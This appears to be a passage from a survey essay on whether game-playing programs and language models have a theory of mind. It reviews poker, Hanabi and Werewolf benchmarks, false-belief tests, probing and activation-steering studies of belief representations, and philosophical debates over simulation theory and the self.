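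In Hanabi, researchers can compare what a language model does with what it writes about its partners. In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a model that receives a hint must explain why its partner gave it, which requires a first-order attribution. When the model gives a hint, it must also state how its partner will interpret it, which requires a second-order attribution. Researchers can then check whether the partner did interpret it that way. The explanations may be unreliable, since a model may write a plausible reason for a hint that it chose on other grounds.

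In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. The wolves know one another, while the villagers must work out who they are from conversation and vote to eliminate suspects. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament of seven language models in which every pair played ten matches. It rates each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, which is sensible because a wolf has to create false beliefs and a villager has to detect the attempt, and a model could be good at only one. But ten matches are few, since two equally good models would produce a result of 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time.

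*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, had added Werewolf and poker to a public site where language models already played chess. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking. Newer models have since replaced both.

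In a separate tournament, nine language models played Texas hold'em for a week. According to *AI Poker Tournament Results*, an online summary by SweetSoftPillow, OpenAI's o3 finished first, winning $36,691 over 3,799 hands, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000. The order of the top two is very weak evidence that o3 is the better player. Pluribus's win rate had a standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand after 10,000 hands, even with a technique that removes much of the luck. With the same technique, the standard error after 3,799 hands would be about 41 thousandths, nearly as large as the rate at which Pluribus beat the professionals.

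Rankings of this kind also don't show how a model wins. A language model has been trained on a great deal of poker advice and might play a reasonable strategy while ignoring its opponents. A researcher could test for this with the simple game at the start of this section, by having the model play one program that never bluffs and another that bluffs with every worthless hand, without telling it which is which. If the model called both equally often after several hundred hands, it would not be modelling its opponents, however much it won. If it learned to call the bluffer and fold to the other, it would be tracking at least their bluffing rates.

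### Whether a model of moves is a model of a mind

A sceptic could say that none of these programs has a theory of mind. Each one computes probabilities for what another player will do, and a program can predict moves without representing a mental state. Povinelli and Vonk raised the same objection about chimpanzees, but it is easier to assess for these programs because researchers know how they are built.

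The objection succeeds against an estimate of q and probably against Maia. Both make predictions from a situation without an explicit representation of what the player has seen, believes or wants. Maia's network may have learned such a representation on its own, but predicting 52% or 57% of moves is not evidence that it has.

ReBeL and the Bayesian Action Decoder, by contrast, predict actions from a variable for what the other player has seen. ReBeL's opponent acts on a card that only he has looked at, and the Bayesian Action Decoder's partner acts on Ann's cards, which Ann cannot see. The programs can calculate what a player will do from what he has seen, or what he must have seen from what he did. They can also use the result for more than one prediction. When ReBeL calculates that an opponent probably has a strong hand, it predicts that he will call a raise, bet again later, and win if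 the cards are shown. This meets the earlier section's standard for knowledge tracking, but only for playing cards.

These programs track who has access to what information, though a sceptic might reply that their variables represent cards, not minds. The opponent's card matters to the calculations because one player has seen it and another has not. If someone turned it face up, its rank would be the same, but ReBeL would no longer need to infer it from how he bets. Hare's experiments tested whether chimpanzees also track who has access to what.

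These programs do not meet the definition that requires full attribution of belief. ReBeL assumes that every poker opponent wants chips, and the Hanabi programs assume that every partner wants points, just as Hare's dominant chimpanzees always wanted the fruit. Suppose Ben is playing poker with his boss and wants her to win. He folds strong hands, and ReBeL infers that they were weak. An inverse planner that included "wants his boss to win" among his possible goals could work out why he folded. ReBeL does not include that goal, so it makes the same kind of error as the observer in the previous section who inferred the wrong goal because she had left out a possible belief. Cicero allows for people departing from the best move, but it does so by imitating human habits, without considering what else they might want.

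Dennett would care less about the difference between these designs than about how widely each program's predictions hold. By that standard too, the programs have theory of mind only in a narrow sense. ReBeL can handle any combination of cards and bets but nothing outside the game, and the Hanabi programs that failed with unfamiliar partners could not even handle another team's conventions.

### Opponent models without a remembered life

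None of these programs has autobiographical memory. Pluribus stores its regrets as running totals over simulated hands and keeps no record of any single hand. DeepStack discards its two lists when a hand ends. Maia models a person from games that Maia did not play in, and the embedding that represents that person contains no particular game. Cicero uses the messages from the current game but does not carry them into the next.

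The program in *Bayes' Bluff* comes closest, since it learns about an opponent from hands that it played itself, but this matters little mathematically. The probability of each hand depends on both players' choices, but the program's own choices are equally probable whatever the opponent's strategy is, so they cancel out when strategies are compared, leaving only what the opponent did. If a different program had played the same 200 hands and passed on the records, the opponent model would be the same.

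That cancellation holds only if the opponent does not react to how the program plays. If Ben starts bluffing less because Ann has been calling more, she has to take her own calls into account to explain the change, as players also must in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. She then needs a record of her own moves as well as his. That record could still be a list of hands written down by somebody else, as long as Ann was labelled in it.

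## What language models do with other people's beliefs

ReBeL's designers built in a variable for the card its opponent has seen. Nobody built such a variable into language models, which learned to answer questions about characters' beliefs while learning to predict text. To find out whether a model represents those beliefs, researchers have to study its answers or the numbers it computes while producing them.

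### The dispute over early models

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, review the early dispute, in which Ullman took part. It began when Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models with children on false-belief stories. Some stories followed the Sally and Anne task, and others involved a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself, or the classic tasks do not measure it.

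Ullman responded by changing small details in the stories, such as what a container is made of. If the popcorn is in a clear plastic bag, anyone can see it, so the label should not matter. Models that had passed the original stories failed altered ones like this.

Later studies also disagreed. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Another group reported that GPT-4 outperformed people on sixth-order questions, while a third found that models' accuracy fell as the order of belief rose. The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows* reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had trouble with the more complex tasks in the ExploreToM framework.

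### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of this disagreement is about what "having" theory of mind means. One researcher may mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and another that it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues compare this to asking whether a program can multiply. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the right answers, but it has not learned the method people learn at school. Most positive findings show matching answers and most negative ones try to show that the computation is different, so both can be correct.

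The review also identifies two ways scores can mislead. Companies keep updating their models, and if the updates include published test questions, a model's score can rise while its underlying computations stay the same. Conversely, a model may fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs, because these stories often require extra reasoning about materials, labels or positions.

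Computing the way people do is a useful goal for language models that psychologists want to use to study the human mind, but it is too strict as a definition of theory of mind. A chimpanzee or a program could represent beliefs in its own way. None of the definitions discussed earlier requires the human method, although several require more than correct answers. It is more useful to ask whether a model applies the same understanding of beliefs and desires across situations.

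### Testing for a single causal model

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies designed to answer that question. The paper argues that a theory of mind should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. An abstract theory gives the same predictions in situations that differ only on the surface. A consistent theory uses the same rules to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. The paper allows that a language model's theory could differ from a human one.

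The first study used a setting called ContainerWorld. Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds only the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a formula that takes into account beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. They agreed less well with the rule "always choose the box", even though that rule gives the right answer 85% of the time.

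The second study moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The drawback of the later film is the wait, which replaces the walk in ContainerWorld. Muchovej and colleagues consider the two settings logically equivalent, so GPT-4o's predictions in one should match its predictions in the other, but the correlation was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions instead, the correlation between the settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

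However, the two settings differ slightly. Jason can take an orange from a box containing both fruits if he dislikes apples, but he cannot watch only the action half of an action-romance if he dislikes romance. He might sensibly wait for a pure action film instead. This difference could change the right answer in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. That is a small share, but Jason should cross the room in only four combinations. Some of the disagreement between GPT-4o's predictions may therefore be reasonable.

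The third study avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o with itself within each setting. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason crossing the room that he dislikes apples and thinks the box is full of them. Given this belief and desire, it should then predict that he will cross the room. In both settings, GPT-4o's inferences often failed this check. They also did not match the results of applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions. This is the strongest of the three results, although Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect consistency without reporting how consistent people are.

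In November 2024, the researchers tested a single model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They read its predictions from its next-token probabilities, so it could not write out its reasoning first.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models that do write one. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran both with and without reasoning. GPT-5, the newest, dates from August 2025.

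Every model got full marks on the Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on the second-order versions. These stories are so well known that the scores mean little. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new problems using seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's. A model earned one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself when asked to explain.

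| Model | Five kinds of alteration (out of 10) | The two hardest kinds (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

In one problem, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the toys himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new form of theory of mind. The comparison between the two versions of Claude supports the first claim, but 14 problems are too few to establish the second.

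In one of the hardest alterations, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But nothing is hiding the flower, so he should see where it is as soon as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues think models fail here because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised the familiar story and did not check what Adu could see. Both could be true, since picturing the scene would have given the model a reason to doubt that the story was the familiar one.

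The study also compares published scores on larger collections of questions. Reasoning models had their clearest advantage on FANToM, in which some characters miss part of a conversation. Chen and colleagues explain that FANToM asks about the same information in several ways to catch models that answer some questions correctly but contradict themselves on others. A model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type correctly, which rewards reliability.

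### Stating a belief and predicting what follows from it

A model that correctly states what someone believes may not use that belief to predict what the person will do. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports early scores on BigToM, a set of short stories with two possible answers to each question. On stories in which the main character has a false belief, GPT-3.5 identified the belief 69% of the time but predicted the resulting action only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. When asked to infer a false belief from a character's action, as inverse planning does, GPT-4 scored 53%, about the same as guessing.

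In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß studied the difference between explicit and applied theory of mind in three small models: Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) and GPT-oss-20B (2025). One of their tests, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story. If a story were about Ben picking up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, the explicit question would be whether he knows the milk is sour. The applied questions would be whether he will buy it and whether buying it would be reasonable.

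Llama answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those that required a judgement. Guessing would score 50%, so its errors were systematic. Presumably it predicted what Ben would do if he knew the milk was sour. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they point to the marble's true location, but Llama could correctly state what Ben knew.

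Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training the model on a related question and its answer raised the score to 37.1%, and doing both raised it to 69.7%. Showing Llama that question and answer without training raised the score to 66.0%, but its score on judgements fell to 14.0%.

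The effect of the reminder suggests that Llama can often predict behaviour from a belief if the belief is stated in its context. It can also work out the belief when asked, but it often fails to do so unprompted and then use the belief to predict behaviour. Saxena and colleagues add that a successful intervention does not prove that the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand, nor does a failed one prove that the knowledge was missing.

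The gap also varied widely. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models. On OpenToM, whose characters have distinct personalities and intentions, it was small, and in one case slightly negative. The most persistent failures were on DynToM, which asks how a character's mental states change from one scene to the next. Llama scored 19.7% and reached only 32.6% when given answered examples. These are small models, and GPT-4 already had a narrower gap on BigToM, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for larger ones.

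### Playing against an adaptive opponent

A player in a repeated game has to choose its own moves based on predictions about someone else. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in two such games. The researchers collected the models' choices between August and October 2025.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice if the employer does not inspect. The employer was a program designed to anticipate the employee's expectations, so an employee who settled into a habit did badly. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly different. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's model, which both shirked in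 more than 95% of rounds, earned 0.371 and 0.359 respectively.

Sohail and colleagues also asked the older models to predict the employer's choice first, then used that prediction to select the best reply. This raised GPT-4.1's average to 0.556 and DeepSeek's to 0.502, and also helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. DeepSeek and Gemini probably gained because they stopped doing the same thing every round.

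The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters so that models could not rely on patterns learned from text. Players faced three computer opponents, the most sophisticated of which reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better.

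The comparison favours GPT-5 in some ways. Its prompt included the history of choices, while people had to remember it and decide within three seconds. People also faced all three opponents in turn, but each GPT-5 agent faced only one. Still, the result is hard to explain as recall of familiar stories, because no text in the training data could contain the right answer for a particular round.

It is less certain whether GPT-5 represented its opponent's beliefs. Sohail and colleagues fitted several formulas to its choices. In the inspection game, the best-fitting formula included second-order beliefs, meaning that the employee considers how its choice will change what the employer expects. But when they used this formula to simulate GPT-5's play, the simulation switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did. A formula can also fit a player's choices without describing how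 the player made them. The opponents followed fixed rules, so GPT-5 might have learned how they reacted to its moves without attributing expectations to them.

### Reading a character's belief from a model's activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from those numbers. Zhu and colleagues used probes on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

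In one of the researchers' stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
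| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The probe calculates

P(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w · x + b)

Here, x is the list of activations from one attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The weights w and the number b come from training the probe on stories with known answers. The function σ turns the result into a probability. A second probe predicts whether the statement is true. If a head's activations encoded only whether the statement is true, the first probe would do no better than guessing across the four rows.

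Probes could detect whether the statement was true from many heads. They could detect the character's belief no better than chance from most heads, but with more than 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers. Some heads carried both kinds of information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in a model that processes video.

Zhu and colleagues describe the information about truth as the model's own belief, hence the "self" in their title. But the label records only what is true in the story. The probes are evidence that the model separates the facts from what Noor thinks, which is a self–other distinction in a modest sense. They do not show that the model represents itself as the one who knows the facts.

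#### What changes when researchers alter the activations

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral used what the probes found by pushing its activations in particular directions as it answered BigToM questions about beliefs. The last column of the table counts stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character's belief was true and when it was false.

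| Direction of the push | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when the belief is false | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes this, and it is untrue" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last push doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs, while a random push had no effect. It also made the model less accurate on true beliefs, so part of the effect was a general bias towards answering that characters are mistaken. This bias cannot explain the whole effect, because the model also answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly for many more stories.

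The same push improved predictions of action much less. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 41%, and the share of stories with correct predictions for both versions rose only from 26% to 31%. This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, since changing the model's answers about a character's belief had little effect on its predictions of what the character would do.

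Later results are mixed. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chulo and Joshi report that a similar method raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to activations related to emotion, but their only evidence is that those activations rose along with the score. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could detect from an agent's activations how settled the agent was on its next action, but pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push.

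### How a model retrieves what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses information about beliefs, as well as where that information is. Their main results are for Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it finds the answer as follows.

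1. It gives each character, object and drink a label for its place in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's label and the cup's label together with the label for the drink. These three labels now form a unit.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, where it will produce its answer.
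4. It looks back for the place in the story where the same two labels are stored, and retrieves the label "second drink".
5. It uses that label to look back again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on another story that had different drinks and introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order. The right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last token from that run into the run with Bob and Carla. If those activations held the word "tea", the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they held the label "first drink", the answer should change to "beer", the first drink in Bob and Carla's story.

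When the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. When they copied activations from after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. This is strong evidence that the model works out which drink to name before it retrieves the word, because a model that only associated certain words with certain answers would not be expected to answer "beer".

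Some stories also state that one character can observe the other. If Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another label that links the two. It uses this label to retrieve information about Carla and add it to Bob's beliefs, so Bob also knows that the cup contains coffee.

The units in this account closely resemble registrations, except that they record an object's state instead of its location. These stories don't require the model to represent how Carla thinks of the cup or to combine her belief with a desire. The looking back is not specific to minds either. Prakash and colleagues consider it a general way for language models to retrieve information from their context window, and a model could presumably use the same steps to find which drink is on which table.

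The experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not why it fails. The stories also state who can observe whom. In the story about the flower, a model has to work that out from where things are, which may be harder. Chen and colleagues describe a method called SimToM, in which a model first lists the events that a character knows about and then answers the question using only those events. They report that models would almost solve BigToM and an older set of Sally-and-Anne stories if they did the first step perfectly.

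*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) offers evidence that the type of network language models use can learn something more systematic. It examines networks that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. As the networks improved, they developed separate representations of what each agent believed. Replacing one agent's belief with another changed the predictions accordingly, and partly replacing it produced predictions in between. This suggests that the networks had learned how beliefs relate to what comes next, rather than memorised cases. But these artificial agents are much simpler than the people in a story, and a network trained only on their behaviour has little else to learn.

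### Pattern matching, separate skills or a general model

Pattern matching probably explains some of the answers language models give, especially to famous stories, but it is no longer a plausible account of everything these models do. In pattern matching, a model recognises a kind of story and gives the answer that usually goes with it. This fits the mistake about the flower and the failures on Ullman's alterations, but not the experiment in which Llama answered "beer" or GPT-5's success against opponents that adapted to its play.

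At the other extreme, a language model might have a general causal model of how people's minds work, with one set of rules connecting what they see, believe, want and do. It could then predict an action from a belief or infer a belief from an action. GPT-4o's predictions in ContainerWorld seemed to come from such a model, but its inferences did not. A defender of the language models could cite Bloom and German's point that failing a test is weak evidence of lacking a concept. This helps to explain Llama's low scores, which rose when it received a reminder. It explains less about GPT-4o, whose answers contradicted one another within the same simple setting.

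The third reading, that models have a patchwork of local skills, best fits the results for models up to 2024. A model may be good at recording what a character knows, fairly good at predicting an action from a stated belief, and poor at inferring a desire, without reliably using the result of one skill in another. This would explain why GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over to the film festival much better than its inferences about desires, and why altering Mistral's activations changed the beliefs it reported more than the actions it predicted.

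Reasoning traces may have changed this. If a model writes "Ben does not know that the milk is sour" before it predicts what he will do, it has given itself the reminder that helped Llama. The skills might still be separate within a single pass, with the written text connecting them. Someone who cares only about how a system behaves could count that as a general model, since the belief would then affect every later prediction. But this would work only if the language model wrote down the right belief, which Claude did not do for Adu.

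Researchers could help decide between these possibilities by running Muchovej and colleagues' tests on recent reasoning models and replacing the film festival with a closer equivalent to the fruit setting. For example, Jason could choose between two food stalls, one with no queue and one with a long wait, each selling one or both of two dishes. He could then avoid the dish he dislikes, as he can with the fruit. If a model's predictions matched across the two settings and agreed with its own inferences about beliefs and desires, the patchwork reading would be much harder to defend.

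## Four meanings of self, and the arguments that theory of mind needs one of them

Researchers ask language models what Noor believes about the milk or which container Jason will open. Neither question mentions the model itself, but several philosophers and psychologists have given reasons to doubt that a system with no self of any kind could answer such questions. They use "self" in four different ways, and an argument that theory of mind needs one kind of self doesn't show that it needs the others.

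### Four things called a self

The least demanding meaning of self is the self–other distinction, which means keeping another person's beliefs separate from one's own. A child who knows that the marble is in the box but says that Sally will look in the basket makes this distinction.

Deschrijver and Palmer, in *Reframing Social Cognition*, divide this ability into representing what someone else believes and detecting that it conflicts with what one believes oneself. Researchers who study movement test the two separately. To test whether the brain represents another person's action, they compare watching a human movement with watching, for example, a bouncing ball. To test whether it detects a conflict, they have people lift one finger while watching someone lift the same finger or a different one. A false-belief story mixes the two abilities, because Sally's belief always conflicts with the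 child's. Deschrijver and Palmer reviewed 51 brain-imaging studies of false belief and argue that activity that researchers usually attribute to representing beliefs may come from detecting conflict. If they are right, some people who fail a false-belief task know what Sally thinks but have trouble handling the disagreement.

A self-model is a system's representation of its own knowledge, goals or likely behaviour. Ann has one if she knows she tends to leave her keys in her coat, and a program has one if it can estimate how often its answers are right. A self-model can be wrong or cover very little.

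An autobiographical self consists of remembered episodes from one's own past, such as the evening Ann locked herself out and waited for Ben on the steps. She could forget that evening and every other one like it and still know that she is careless with keys.

Self-attribution of mind means a system's statements that it is conscious, sentient or a person. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked language models about their own consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and soul, and found that the models' self-attributions could change without a detectable change in theory of mind. Such statements may or may not report felt selfhood, the experience of being someone. A one-line program can print "I am conscious", and a newborn baby may well feel something without being able to say so.

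### Using one's own mind as a model

The best-known argument starts from simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed further. Suppose Ann wants to predict whether Ben will take his umbrella. She imagines thinking that it is raining and wanting to stay dry, and runs her own decision-making on these pretended inputs. She reaches a pretended decision to take the umbrella and attributes it to Ben instead of acting on it. She needs no stored information about how people make decisions, because she uses her own ability to make them.

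In Goldman's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets it out, this takes three stages. Ann simulates Ben's state of mind, looks inward and recognises the result as a decision to take the umbrella, and then judges that Ben has made that decision. This gives an argument that theory of mind needs a self-model:

1. People understand others by running their own decision-making on pretended beliefs and desires.
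2. To attribute the result to someone else, they must first recognise it in themselves by introspection.
3. Anyone who can recognise her own mental states in this way has a self-model.
4. Therefore, understanding others requires a self-model.

#### The theory view

Supporters of theory-theory think people predict others by applying general principles about minds, usually without being aware of them, and so don't have to simulate. One principle is that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, he will normally decide to take it. Some theory-theorists think children work out these principles from evidence, as scientists do, while others think much of this knowledge is innate. Either way, Ann can apply the principle to Ben without imagining anything, just as an engineer can calculate how an aeroplane will behave in a storm without building a model of it.

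It is hard to tell whether people use a theory or simulation. To work out why Ben opened the drawer, Ann needed to know how likely he was to open it if he wanted the key and thought it was there. She could estimate that probability from a theory of how people plan, or by imagining herself in his position. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum favoured the first explanation, but they accepted that simulation could produce the same judgements, as Gordon (2025) points out in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*.

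The two accounts suggest different mistakes. A simulator who fails to set aside her own habits will attribute them to the other person. Suppose that even when Ann thinks the key is in the drawer, she usually checks her bag first and goes straight to the drawer only 30% of the time. If she uses that figure for Ben instead of the original 90%, her estimate of the probability that he wants the scissors rises from 31% to 53%. Simulation theorists expect such self-centred errors to be common, because setting aside one's own preferences takes effort. A theory-theorist can reply that people may simply hold the theory that others are like them.

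Many philosophers now think that people do both. Heal, for example, limits simulation to rational thinking. To predict how a strong sleeping pill will affect Ben, Ann has to know what the drug does, because she cannot find out by imagining that she has taken one too.

Dennett doubted that simulation is a real alternative to having a theory. If Ann imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what she imagined would depend on what she knew about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being Ben should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that Ann is much more like Ben than like a bridge, so her decision-making can follow the same course as his without her knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected that she must at least assume that they are alike, which is already a small theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one answer is that Ann and Ben must be alike,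 but Ann does not have to know that they are.

This answer seems right, but it also implies a limit on simulation. A system that makes decisions very differently from people cannot predict their decisions just by making its own. Stockfish, for example, plays far better chess than Maia but is worse at predicting an amateur's moves.

#### Whether simulation needs introspection

Gordon accepts that people simulate but denies that they need introspection to do it. He builds on an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans that if someone asks Ann whether she believes it is raining, she considers whether it is raining rather than examining her mind. Gordon thinks she can do the same while imagining that she is Ben. She considers whether it is raining, as things look from where he is, and learns what he believes without inspecting any state of her own.

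Goldman objects that introspection is still necessary to explain how people acquire concepts such as belief and desire. Michael, in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, finds part of this objection compelling but thinks a much weaker kind of self-knowledge can answer it. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that someone who says "I want the key" is expressing a wish, not reporting one she has observed in herself. On this view, a child can learn to talk about wanting without first looking inward to find out what wanting is.

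Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, reverses the order that Goldman assumes. He argues that people know their own beliefs and desires by applying their theory of mind to themselves, interpreting so quickly and unconsciously that it feels like direct access. He makes an exception for perceptions and mental images, which he thinks people can introspect. Part of his evidence is that people often confabulate, sincerely giving false explanations of their own attitudes. For example, Ben might take his umbrella out of habit but, when asked why, say he thought it looked like rain, which is the same explanation an onlooker would give.

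If Carruthers is right, theory of mind produces self-models, so it cannot depend on already having one. But his view is controversial. Confabulation shows that people sometimes interpret themselves wrongly, but it does not show that they never have direct access to what they believe. It would also be odd if Ann's ability to interpret people could draw on her beliefs when she considers Ben but not when she considers herself.

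The argument from simulation therefore depends on two disputed claims: that people must simulate others to understand them, and that simulation requires introspection. The second is weaker, because Gordon has described a way to simulate without introspection.

#### Other people as subjects

Another of Gordon's arguments comes closer to felt selfhood. He thinks that representing something as having a mind means representing it as a subject, another "I", and that this in turn means representing it as something whose place one could imagine taking. A creature that could not imagine being in another's place therefore could not think of anyone as having a mind.

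The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Gordon co-wrote, raises the good objection that such a creature might still explain and predict what others do with a theory of their internal states, without thinking of these as the states of an "I". That would be enough for theory of mind as most researchers define it. Gordon's argument also concerns how the creature represents others, so it does not show that the creature must feel like someone or claim to be a person.

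#### Agents that infer goals with their own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built simulation into simple artificial agents, which makes it possible to list what simulation requires. Each agent has a policy, a neural network that assigns a probability to every action it could take. In simplified form:

own action = f(situation, own goal, estimate of the other's goal)

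To interpret another agent, it runs the same network from the other's position on the grid and swaps the two goals:

other's action = f(situation from the other's position, estimate of the other's goal, own goal)

After the other agent moves, the program adjusts its estimate of that agent's goal to make the move more probable. In effect, it looks for the goal that would have led it to make the same move. It then uses the new estimate to choose its next move.

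In one game, two agents moved around a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent had one colour as its goal and could not see which colour the other had. Their shared score was the square of the number of coins they collected in the first agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the remaining colour. If they had three coins in each goal colour, a fourth in either would add 7 points. A first coin in the remaining colour would subtract 1 point, and a second would subtract 3 more. Each agent therefore benefited from finding out its partner's goal colour.

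The simulating agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the remaining colour. Raileanu and colleagues also tested three designs that did not infer goals, and these collected about the same number of each. Two of the three could predict their partner's next move about half the time, but this did not help them choose coins. In a competitive game over scarce items, the simulating agents won about 75–80% of the time against these three designs. Across all the games, the simulating agents correctly identified the other agent's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

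In another game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through. Simulation worked only because every agent had learned both roles. An agent that had never walked to a goal could not have used its own policy to interpret a partner that was walking to one. The simulating agents' advantage was smaller in this game, partly because they took longer to infer their partner's goal.

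These agents need a decision procedure, a representation of their own goal and a way to tell their own position from the other agent's. They do not need a biography. Training shaped the network, but the agents keep no record of past episodes and start each new one by treating all of the other agent's possible goals as equally likely. They do not introspect either, because no part of the program examines a decision and identifies it as one. This supports Gordon, but only for goals. Both agents can see the whole grid, so neither has to deal with a false belief about where things are. Raileanu and colleagues also assume that the other agent is just like the one modelling it, and leave departures from that assumption to future work.

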